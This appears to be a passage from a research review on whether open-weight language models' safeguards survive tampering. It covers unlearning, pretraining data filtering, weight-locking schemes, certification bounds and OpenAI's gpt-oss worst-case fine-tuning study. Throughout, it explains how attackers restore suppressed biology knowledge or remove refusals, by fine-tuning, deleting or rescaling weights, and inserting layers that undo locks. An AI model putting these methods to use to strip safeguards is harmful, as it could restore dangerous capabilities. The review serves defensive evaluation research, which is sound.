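In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared unlearning with ordinary refusal training. They tested two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, on a 7-billion-parameter model that originally scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions. They also trained a third version to refuse questions about the same topics. They scored all three on the answer letter the model gave the highest probability, even if it would have refused to answer.

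| WMDP biology accuracy | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuned on 10 general biology texts | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Internal activations edited | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Selected weights deleted | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Optimized text added before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

Ten texts on general biology cannot have taught the RMU model the answers to hundreds of specialized questions. It is even harder to explain the results in the last two rows as new learning. Deleting 0.9% of the RMU model's weights raised its score by 24 percentage points, and deleting weights cannot add knowledge. Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning obscures knowledge much as refusal training does. NPO resisted the attacks best, but it also lowered the model's general knowledge score by six points.

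RMU's developers had assumed an attacker who could not change the weights, so these attacks went beyond what they had claimed. But once someone has found the added text, it can be used without access to the weights, and RMU's developers had reported that a standard attack of this type failed. Łucki and colleagues got it to work by adapting it to RMU. When they tried to read the answers directly from the RMU model's inner layers, the best result was 31.8%, close to guessing. A tester could easily have concluded from this that the knowledge was gone, although it was still there.

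Other teams reached similar conclusions. Hu and colleagues (2024) reversed unlearning by fine-tuning on harmless text. In tests on dual-use biology, they needed no more than 15 examples and eight training steps, according to a comparison by O'Brien and colleagues. Che and colleagues (2025) attacked eight methods for removing abilities, using at most 128 examples and 16 steps in similar tests, and all eight were vulnerable to some extent. The team recommends tampering with a model to measure what it can do, since a short round of fine-tuning can reveal abilities that safety training has suppressed. Such tests are also useful for closed models, whose developers can run them before release.

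Newer unlearning methods still have this weakness. Fine-tuning, deleting weights and removing particular internal features defeated the methods in *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), often restoring accuracy to nearly its original level. Training on biology texts also restored knowledge of cybersecurity, but fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the forgotten knowledge. Fine-tuning on harmless data is a useful test because it exposed hidden knowledge in RepNoise and TAR, but a model that passes may still contain hidden knowledge.

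### How much a WMDP score can show

A score near 25% on WMDP doesn't show whether knowledge was removed, hidden or never learned. A higher score doesn't necessarily show knowledge either. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. When they gave three language models the answer options without the questions, the models scored between 50% and 55%, and all three got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right.

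If tampering raises a model's score from 25% to 45%, the model may have recovered its knowledge of biology, or it may only have become better at spotting likely answers. Three of the four results for NPO in the table above are in this range. The RMU model's scores of 62% and 65% are much harder to explain by such shortcuts.

O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter versions of the test. One leaves out the 405 questions. The other shows the model only the question and counts whichever of the four answers it assigns the highest probability as its choice. Llama 3.1 8B scored 72% on the full set, 65% on the first version and 46% on the second.

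### Keeping the knowledge out of training

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained language models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 research papers on such topics, which gave a blocklist of 6,178 terms. They then flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms. In a test, this rule caught 98% of the relevant documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were relevant.

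The strong version of the filter discarded every suspect document, which made up about 8% of the main training data. The weak version did the same for most of the training, but in the last stage it used a second model to review the suspect documents and keep the harmless ones. Even if the second model had reviewed suspect documents throughout training, filtering would have added less than 1% to the amount of computation.

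The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text). The last 50 billion came from a mix with more scientific writing and exercises.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP biology, without the 405 shortcut questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
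| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

On the full set, the filtered models seem to have kept a good deal of knowledge. But with the options hidden, they scored at or barely above chance, so skill at multiple-choice tests probably explains much of their score on the full set. The filters did little damage to general knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on the WMDP developers' collection of threat-related biology papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The blocklist came from the same collection, so the attacker had the kind of text the filter was designed to remove.

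For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking fine-tunes a model to scramble its internal activations on harmful text and leave them unchanged on other text. They chose it because Che and colleagues had found it the most tamper-resistant method they tested. Before any tampering, it suppressed the biology knowledge about as well as filtering did, but the filtered models resisted harmful fine-tuning more than ten times as long.

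Circuit breaking and data filtering differed most clearly when the models were fine-tuned on harmless data. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. One would expect this if circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge and the filtered models had never learned it.

An attack that changed the filtered models' internal activations was surprisingly effective at raising their multiple-choice scores, but it did not raise their scores when the options were hidden. The researchers suspect that it mainly taught the models to take multiple-choice tests. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them more resistant to this attack and to prompts containing sample questions with answers.

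### Was the attack strong enough?

O'Brien and colleagues compared their fine-tuning attack with ten earlier studies that had tried to recover dual-use biology knowledge, and theirs used the most steps and the most examples. They also released the models so that others can attack them.

The testing was much less thorough by the rules that came out of the image-classifier failures. The researchers ran only four fine-tuning attacks on each model, two that updated all the weights and two that used LoRA, all with the same data and learning rate. They reported the average of the four rather than the worst. They had tried mixing in harmless text, which didn't help the attacks. A better warm-up was part of what broke TAR, and in the researchers' own side experiment with related models, a warm-up phase made attacks slightly more successful. But they don't mention using one in the main attacks.

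An attack adapted to filtering would also differ from one adapted to TAR. Filtering creates no obstacle to training that a clever schedule could avoid, so the attacker needs to find an efficient way to teach the model. Research papers may not be the best teaching material, so an attacker could try textbooks or questions with worked answers, or cover the basics of virology before specialized work. O'Brien and colleagues tried none of this, and they acknowledge that other attacks would probably recover more.

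In the 2026 experiment in which rescaling the weights erased filtering's advantage, Rosati and colleagues trained the released models directly on biology questions. After fewer than 300 steps, the filtered model scored 45% on questions it had not seen, or 54% with rescaling. However, 45% is no better than the score from always picking the longest answer, so some of the improvement may have come from better test-taking.

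It isn't clear what happened at 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues write that their models resisted fine-tuning up to that point, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) cites the same experiment as showing that it takes up to 10,000 steps to recover the lost ability. In either case, the amount of computation required would not stop a serious attacker. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a full attack of this kind costs about $50 in rented computing time if the attacker already has the data.

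Getting the data could cost far more. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP developers spent over $200,000 on their datasets and questions, which cover only relatively harmless material. They guess that collecting good training data might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help.

Fine-tuning can cheaply undo the effect of leaving data out of training if those data are easy to get, as happened with protein models. These models learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, and biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters without any proteins from viruses. The largest became clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but stayed about as good with other proteins. Most viral sequences are public, though, and fine-tuning on the missing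 ones restored the largest model's performance for less than $80, using under half a percent as much data as the original training.

Larger models needed more fine-tuning to recover, so filtering might become a more serious obstacle in much larger ones. They learned faster during fine-tuning but had more to catch up on. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and they measured how well it made predictions about viral proteins, not its ability to cause harm.

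### What filtering leaves open

A model can use information it never learned if a user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Models trained on filtered data did well when the prompt included the abstract, so they would probably also do well with a search tool that finds such text. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the information in the prompt. But when the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied information, every defense they tried failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

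How much this matters depends on what the attacker can find. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can retrieve dangerous information, a person can look it up too, so the model may add little. That argument works for a simple fact, but it is weaker if the attacker has found ten technical papers and needs help understanding and combining them.

Mislabelled training data is another problem. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls accurately labelling so much text a critical challenge. A filter strict enough to catch nearly everything also discards a lot of harmless text, as the blocklist figures show. The blocklist included ordinary terms such as "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics", so a model trained on the filtered data would probably be less useful to a virology student.

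*Beyond Data Filtering* discusses an alternative that tolerates more labeling mistakes. During training, the developer steers what the model learns from harmful documents into a small set of weights, then deletes those weights before release. If a harmful document is unlabeled, part of what the model learns from it still ends up in those weights. In one set of experiments the paper cites, the approach worked even when the labels caught only half of the harmful examples.

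Developers can also filter out individual tokens instead of whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this on medical topics, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Removing tokens suppressed medical ability as much as removing documents did, with less harm to other abilities, and it became more effective as the models grew. For the largest models, they report a 7,000-fold slowdown on medical text, measured in training computation.

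### Attempts to improve on filtering

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether teaching filtered models false information would work better than leaving them ignorant. They rewrote threat-related papers to contain errors and added them to the models' training data. This made the models slightly slower to learn the real material in one test, but it often raised their WMDP scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models more familiar with the subject, which helped them guess answers.

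Lee and colleagues (2025) started instead from a model that had already been through unlearning and trained a new model to imitate its outputs, a technique called distillation. The new model copies the old one's behavior but not its weights, so it shouldn't inherit knowledge that unlearning hid but didn't remove. The method requires training another model. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Lee and colleagues tried it only on models of up to 500 million parameters and attacked them for at most 500 steps. The results are promising, but they provide little evidence about models big enough to be dangerous.

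Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with unlearning during the original training, and also used medicine as the stand-in. They removed the most medical fifth of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. These extra steps added about 2% to the computation.

Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until each could predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. At about a billion parameters, the model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, while the DETER model needed 2.09 million, or 20 times as many. This ratio grew with model size, starting at 3 in the smallest model. The test was in one respect better than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, because they tried several learning rates on each model and counted the fastest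 result.

The results are much less impressive in absolute terms. At about 41,000 tokens per attack step, filtering alone resisted the attack for two or three steps and DETER for about 51. O'Brien and colleagues had reported that filtering resisted thousands of steps. The two studies used different models and subjects, but the gap may come mainly from how each defined a successful attack. Glarou and Jaggi count an attack as successful once the model predicts the wording of medical papers well enough, and a model can get better at that by learning their style and vocabulary.

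Their results support this explanation. In the 521-million-parameter model with filtering alone, the error on medical questions was slightly higher when the attack succeeded than at the start. The attacker had matched the unfiltered model on medical papers without improving the model's answers to medical questions. The 20-fold figure therefore doesn't measure how long DETER protects medical knowledge. The billion-parameter DETER model stayed worse on medical questions than the one with filtering alone, even after 16 million tokens. But by then, a model with token-level filtering, following Rathi and Radford, was doing about as badly as the DETER model.

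It is also uncertain why DETER works. The extra steps might remove medical knowledge that the filter missed, or they might leave the weights in a state from which medicine is slow to learn. In the second case, an attacker might find a way around the obstacle, as happened with TAR. Glarou and Jaggi leave this to future work. They trained each model once and attacked it only by fine-tuning on medical papers. None of the independent retests from 2026 covered DETER or distillation after unlearning, so the evidence for both comes from their developers.

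### Which harms can filtering prevent?

Filtering seems best suited to harms that require precise, specialized knowledge, such as how to produce a pathogen. This knowledge comes from a small share of the training data, and a model can't easily work it out from the rest.

Filtering does much less against harmful behavior that needs no special knowledge, such as writing abuse or agreeing to help with a crime. Two other teams had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with two 1.7-billion-parameter models, one trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out. After fine-tuning on harmful requests and answers, the filtered model complied almost as much as the other. It was also considerably more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that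 filtering cannot reliably prevent such behavior because the behavior requires a certain style of response rather than precise knowledge.

Many harms are somewhere in between. A fraudster mostly needs fluent writing, which every useful language model can produce. Someone attacking computer networks needs some specialized knowledge, but much of it overlaps with ordinary programming and system administration, so filtering it all out would probably make the model worse at legitimate work. O'Brien and colleagues tested only biology, and their models were weak even for their size. The unfiltered one scored 53% on WMDP biology, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B. A more capable model might fill gaps in its knowledge better by reasoning, or filtering might weaken it more, as the trends in medicine and protein models suggest.

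## Can resistance to fine-tuning be proved?

No published method comes with a proof that a safeguard survives an attacker who can fine-tune the model however they choose. Two papers from 2026 show that some natural approaches to such a proof fail. A proof was still worth pursuing because researchers had found proofs of robustness for image classifiers that no later attack could overturn.

### Randomized smoothing

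A certified defense comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. The most scalable method is randomized smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest guarantee possible without further assumptions about the classifier. The program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise on each color value has standard deviation $\sigma$, the top class wins with probability at least $p_A$, and every other class has probability at most $p_B$. Then no change to the image smaller than

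$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the answer. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the color values, which run from 0 to 1. $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes -1.28.

With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is $0.25 \times 2.56 = 0.64$. An attacker could reach that radius by changing 100 color values by about 16 levels each, out of 255.

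The proof works because altering the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote can change only slightly, whatever the classifier does. This holds however the attacker found the change, even if nobody had thought of the attack when the defender published.

Certification has serious drawbacks. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. Certifying one image took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds. The added noise also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, to 67% for the classifier used at radius 0.5 and 44% for the one used at radius 3.

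The guarantee does not cover changes larger than the radius. An attacker can also make the vote so close that the program declines to answer. Most importantly for open-weight models, the guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so it does not hold when someone runs the underlying network without the noise.

Researchers have only partly extended the method to language models. *CluCERT* (2025) describes its use on text as limited, and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies models that read both images and text, but only against changes to the image.

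### What a certificate for weights would have to bound

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, applied the same mathematics to weights. They add noise to the weights instead of the input. If $S(\theta)$ is the model's average safety score under this noise, and fine-tuning turns the weights $\theta$ into $\theta'$, then

$$S(\theta') \ge \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(S(\theta)) - \frac{\|\theta' - \theta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

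This holds for any fine-tuning method, including ones nobody has invented, but the guaranteed score falls as the weights move further. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B kept a safety score of at least 0.9 with noise of $\sigma = 0.003$. Starting from 0.9, the guarantee drops to 0.5 once the total distance moved across all 7 billion weights reaches $1.28 \times 0.003$, or about 0.004. Shifting every weight by one millionth moves the model about 0.08, roughly twenty times that distance.

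Chen and colleagues call the guarantee loose and show that it improves in proportion to the noise a model can tolerate. But the main problem is that the attacker decides how far to move the weights, however large the radius is. The attacker can also skip the noise that the guarantee assumes. The guarantee is more useful to a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, because the company can add the noise and stop training at a set distance.

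A certificate against someone who has the weights has to bound the attacker's costs instead. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, define such a bound. A locked model $g$ has a locking factor of $\kappa$ if, for every task and every target level of performance $p$,

$$C(g \to p) \ge \kappa \cdot C(f \to p)$$

where $f$ is the original model and $C$ is the processor time needed by the cheapest strategy that reaches the target. If a strategy involves searching for good settings, the failed trials count toward its cost. $C$ has to cover a wide range of strategies. In the threat model of Zloczower and colleagues, for example, the attacker chooses the data, the training objective, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the learning-rate schedule and the number of steps.

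A lock can increase the computation an attacker needs only up to a point, because someone with enough computing power can train a comparable model from scratch or distill one from the locked model's outputs. Sakamoto and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker's compute budget is well below what either method requires.

Even a limited bound is hard to prove because the theory of training mostly establishes that a certain number of steps is enough to reach a goal, whereas a defender needs to prove that some minimum number is necessary.

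### Spectral deformation

In 2025, Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues proposed a lock that makes all further training too slow and unstable to succeed (*Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*). They compared it to the digital rights management locks on films and music, and discussed laws against breaking such locks.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, published in February 2026 by much of the same team, describes the method, SpecDef, in detail. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, called its singular values. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of selected layers by a number $\alpha$, such as 10,000, then adds layers that cancel the extra stretching. The model's answers stay the same, but the loss curves much more sharply. Training steps of ordinary size therefore overshoot, as in the one-weight model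 that illustrated TAR's instability. Steps small enough to avoid overshooting are so small that rounding erases them.

In the team's tests, attackers tried to teach Llama-3.1-8B models enough biology to score 60% on WMDP. At the highest learning rate, all ten earlier defenses failed within about 20 to 126 steps, compared with 10 for an undefended model. The filtered *Deep Ignorance* model lasted longest. With SpecDef at $\alpha = 10{,}000$, the model broke down at every learning rate tested. SpecDef was less reliable against harmful fine-tuning, where some runs still succeeded at $\alpha = 10{,}000$ and all of them broke down only at $\alpha = 1{,}000{,}000$. SpecDef barely changed the model's general ability before the attacks, but it also blocks harmless fine-tuning.

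The paper calls the slowdown provable, which is too strong. Its formulas are standard guarantees that training will succeed within a certain number of steps, and that number rises with the curvature. They don't set a minimum number of steps, so they don't prove that training must take longer. The paper also reports that at small values of $\alpha$, optimizers that adjust the step size for each weight could train faster than before.

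Its most important result concerns attackers. Let $M$ be the largest singular value in a network with $n$ weight matrices. By inserting at most $(k-1)n$ extra layers, an attacker can spread the stretching out and reduce the largest singular value to

$$M^{1/k}$$

If $M$ is a million and $k$ is 3, it falls to 100. If the defender chooses an enormous $\alpha$, the attacker needs only a few more layers.

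The team tested this on a 360-million-parameter model with every layer locked. Undoing the lock took about 4 times as many parameters at $\alpha = 100{,}000$ and about 10 times as many at $\alpha = 10$ million, so making the lock 100 times stronger only increased the number of parameters needed by a factor of about 2.5. Even against the stronger lock, the attack needed 9.3 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming computers have.

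The paper considers an attacker who knows how the lock works and has the resources to train a model several times larger, but not to build or distill a new one. The proof assumes that the network is simple, that its inputs are bounded, and that its parts other than the weight matrices don't stretch their inputs much. With further conditions, it also covers common designs such as transformers. Another theorem shows that, under similar assumptions, changing the weight matrices is the only way to increase the curvature without limit.

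From this, the paper concludes that the attack works against any safeguard that relies on slowing harmful training, which is more than it proves. It dismisses other ways of slowing training, such as trapping the model at a bad solution, by citing research on why they are unlikely to work. The theorem also shows only that attackers can reduce the singular values, and the evidence that this restores the original training speed comes from experiments.

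Undoing SpecDef may take even less effort. The SpecDef paper concedes that an attacker could merge each altered layer with the one that compensates for it, and Sakamoto and colleagues argue that informed attackers can reverse locks of this general type with negligible effort. But the SpecDef paper also reports that simple attempts at rescaling made the model numerically unstable.

### A model with no dangerous information can still learn quickly

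Showing that a model's weights contain no information about a dangerous subject is not enough to prove resistance to fine-tuning, because the model might still learn the subject quickly. Rosati and colleagues proved this in October 2026 in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*.

Their simplest counterexample is a model with one weight, $a$. The input $X$ is either 1 or -1, the correct answer is $X$ itself, and the model's output is $aX$. The developer releases it with $a = 0$, so its output is always zero and contains no information about the answer. The loss is $(a-1)^2/2$, whose gradient at $a = 0$ is -1. One training step with a learning rate of 1 therefore moves $a$ to 1, and the model gets every answer right. The developer could have reached $a = 0$ without training on this task, so filtering the training data gives no better guarantee.

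A model with two weights shows that the same lack of information is also compatible with the opposite result. Let the output be $abX$. The weights (0, 1) and (0, 0) both give an output of zero. From (0, 1), one step of gradient descent leads to (1, 1), where the model is perfect. From (0, 0), both gradients are zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights, though an attacker could still escape by setting one of them to a nonzero value by hand. A guarantee based only on information content would have to be the same for both models, so it can't exceed one step.

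Relearning time can also change while information content stays the same. Rosati and colleagues proved this for a one-weight model in which only the position of the harmful example in the training sequence varied. They saw a similar pattern in a small language model, which tended to relearn material faster if that material had come late in the original training.

These examples rule out a universal guarantee, but they don't show that real models relearn dangerous subjects in one step. The toy models already contain everything needed except one number, whereas learning to produce a pathogen involves many facts. The attacker's training data also contain the answer in each example. Removing information from a model can therefore still force an attacker to find data, at least for facts that the model can't infer from the information left in it, but it doesn't limit how quickly the model learns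 once the attacker has the data.

### Rescaling and the choice of optimizer

The gradient explains why rescaling can make a model learn faster without changing its answers. Suppose a model's output depends only on the product $ab$, and let $g$ be the slope of the loss with respect to that product. The gradient is $gb$ for $a$ and $ga$ for $b$, so one small training step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

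$$(a - \eta g b)(b - \eta g a) \approx ab - \eta g\,(a^2 + b^2)$$

The pairs (1, 1) and (8, 1/8) have the same product, but $a^2 + b^2$ is 2 for the first and about 64 for the second. The same step therefore changes the second model's output about 32 times as much.

Language models contain many such pairs. A transformer calculates how much attention to give each earlier word by multiplying "query" weights by "key" weights, so multiplying one set by 8 and dividing the other by 8 leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Rosati and colleagues used this rescaling to speed up fine-tuning of the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model, and scaled in the other direction to slow down fine-tuning of the unfiltered one. The table shows the results after 293 training steps.

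| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, slowed | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, sped up | 69.3% | 54.0% |

By the paper's reasoning, a robust guarantee has to hold for the fastest version of a model that an attacker can easily reach, so a fair comparison would speed up both models. Rosati and colleagues did not try this with the unfiltered model, so filtering might still have an advantage. The sped-up filtered model also remained six points behind on new questions, although 100 questions are too few to measure that gap reliably.

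They used plain gradient descent at a single learning rate. Another optimizer might have given a different result, as the toy model shows. The table gives the change in $ab$ as a multiple of the step size, if the slope stays the same.

| How the optimizer moves each weight | From (1, 1) | From (8, 1/8) |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its gradient (plain gradient descent) | 2 | about 64 |
| By a fixed amount (roughly the first step of Adam, a common optimizer) | 2 | about 8 |
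| By a fixed percentage of the weight | 2 | 2 |

Rescaling makes the model learn 32 times as fast with the first optimizer, four times as fast with the second and no faster with the third. If the developer had released the weights as (1, 1) and tested only plain gradient descent, the model would have looked far more resistant than the identical model with weights (8, 1/8).

The learning rate can mislead a tester in the same way. In another experiment, Rosati and colleagues attached a small news classifier to a frozen language model and scaled down one of its fixed matrices. All versions gave the same outputs before training. The version with the full-size matrix typically learned the task in one step, the version at one-fiftieth scale took 306 steps, and versions at even smaller scales didn't learn it within 500. But the one-fiftieth version would train exactly like the full-size one at a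 learning rate 2,500 times as high, so its apparent resistance came entirely from the choice of learning rate.

Testing a few learning rates may not be enough to judge how well a model resists fine-tuning. Researchers scrubbed a tiny language model's ability to tell two news topics apart, then found that rescaling the model cut relearning from 280 steps to 25. They tried three learning rates on each version, but the highest worked best for both, so an even higher one might have narrowed the gap.

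### What might still work

A proof could cover an attacker who is limited to certain methods. DLR-Lock, which Sakamoto and colleagues developed at Apple, increases the memory needed to train a model. A running model can discard each layer's result once the next layer has used it, but training normally has to keep these results to compute the gradient. DLR-Lock replaces certain large blocks of the model with chains of about 140 to 150 thin layers that do nearly the same job, so training has many more results to store.

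Sakamoto and colleagues proved that the cost of fine-tuning then rises at least in proportion to $d/r$, where $d$ is the width of the model and $r$ the width of the thin layers. The proof assumes that the attacker stores every intermediate result, that these results take up most of the memory, and that the locked model needs as much training text as the original. Attackers can save memory by recomputing some results, so the proof doesn't cover every attack.

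When the researchers allowed this on a 600-million-parameter model, they estimated that an attacker would need at least 6.4 times as much computation, from 4.8 times as much training text and a third more computation per piece of text. They tested four learning rates, so a better attack could lower that figure. It's also small in absolute terms, since 6.4 times the cost that *Badllama 3* reported for an 8-billion-parameter model is about $3.

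Locking also makes the model worse for honest users. The locked model's MMLU score fell from 40.3% to 36.8%, and harmless fine-tuning took more compute. At the strongest setting, an 8-billion-parameter model took up to 2.35 times as long to process short inputs. An attacker could also turn the locked model back into an ordinary one with roughly the compute used to lock it, then share the result so that others don't have to repeat the work.

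Cryptography might offer stronger guarantees, but the proofs so far cover very little. *Secret Coordinates*, a student project by Choi at MIT, uses a secret key to rescale a model's weights without changing its outputs, so that people with the key can edit the model more easily than people without it. Choi proved that this works for one narrow type of edit to a two-layer linear model, which is far simpler than any language model.

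Other proposals assume that their defenses will stay in place. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) adds a layer that blocks the gradients from selected harmful examples, and assumes that nobody can easily remove the protected component after release. Anyone with ordinary open weights can delete a layer, so something outside the model would have to prevent its removal.

Special hardware might prevent fine-tuning. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* suggests exploring hardware attestation, in which a chip proves that it is running approved software, and functional encryption, which lets people compute a permitted result from encrypted data without seeing the data. A developer could release encrypted weights that only approved chips can use. But users could then no longer inspect the model, alter it or run it wherever they liked, so it would not be open-weight in the usual sense.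 An attacker could still train an unlocked copy on the model's outputs.

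## How do developers and governments use evidence about tampering?

Most developers of open-weight models have published little evidence about tampering. The main exception is OpenAI, which assumed in its case for releasing gpt-oss that attackers could remove the safeguards.

A developer can defend a release by arguing either that the safeguard will hold or that the model isn't capable enough to cause severe harm even if the safeguard fails. The first argument is hard to believe after the retests of RepNoise, TAR and later defenses.

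The second argument can still hold if a safeguard is broken, but a weak test can make it look sound when it isn't. The developer has to find out how capable an attacker could make the model. If the developer's attack is weak, the attacked model gets a low score and the release looks safe.

### The gpt-oss study

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They point out that the developers of earlier open models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had reported how often the released model refused unsafe requests, but a determined attacker would not use the released version.

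The assumed attacker had technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but lacked the means to build a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is far stronger than the one who removed Llama 2's refusals for under $200.

The researchers used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that earns a high score. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it still did well on general benchmarks. For biology, they added specialist datasets and trained the model to search the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges from public competitions.

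One biology test, which asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, shows why testing only the released model wasn't enough. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning it beat the human expert baseline of about 20%.

The researchers compared the fine-tuned model with a no-refusal version of OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They worked on four further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks.

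| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
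| SecureBio's four tests, on average | Similar | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |

Fine-tuning barely improved the model's hacking ability. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, no model succeeded without hints. The released model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals didn't help.

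OpenAI's threshold for concern is "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The company had already judged o3 to be below this threshold. Its own Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was also below it in both fields, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). SecureBio and the evaluation organization METR gave feedback on the study, but OpenAI made the decision to release the model.

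### Was OpenAI's attack strong enough?

OpenAI's attack was much stronger than most of the attacks researchers have used to test safeguards, and OpenAI also checked whether other methods would do better. In cybersecurity, it tried methods such as training on successful solutions and having the model choose among several possible next steps, but none added more than four percentage points. In biology, taking the most common of many answers didn't help either. These checks are some evidence that the main attack was not a poor one.

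Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Their training data were fairly small and didn't cover some important skills, such as finding unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only basic tools, and they didn't try training it further on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data. Most of their tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

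Many of the model's hacking failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools and giving up on promising approaches too early, and had little to do with its hacking skill. Better software around the model might fix some of these problems without changing the weights. A conclusion that a model is too weak to be dangerous can therefore become outdated after release.

The study also provides evidence about data filtering. OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size, but gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as its general ability would suggest. The researchers judged this by comparing it with o4-mini, a closed model of similar ability whose training data had not been cut in the same way. Casper and colleagues take the result as a sign that the effectiveness of filtering depends heavily on how developers do it. Halving the datasets is much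 milder than the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance*, which discarded every suspect document.

The comparison with other open models has a different bias. The researchers did not fine-tune those models for harm, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the others than it was. The bias therefore strengthens the claim that the release added little risk, but it doesn't help show that gpt-oss was safe in absolute terms.

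### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If $H_{\text{new}}$ measures what an attacker could do with the new model after the best available attack, and $H_{\text{old}}$ measures the same for the best alternative, then the release adds

$$\max(0,\; H_{\text{new}} - H_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose the new model would score 60 on some measure of dangerous capability after an attack, and a tamper-resistant safeguard would reduce this to 50. If attackers can already download an unprotected model that scores 58, the safeguard lowers the capability available to them by only two points, because most would use the other model instead. If the best alternative scores 40, the safeguard lowers it by the full ten points.

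A safeguard therefore matters most on the most capable open model, where the marginal-risk argument for omitting one is weakest because the developer can't point to an equally good alternative. The developer of the second-best model can point to the best one, but only because someone else has already released it.

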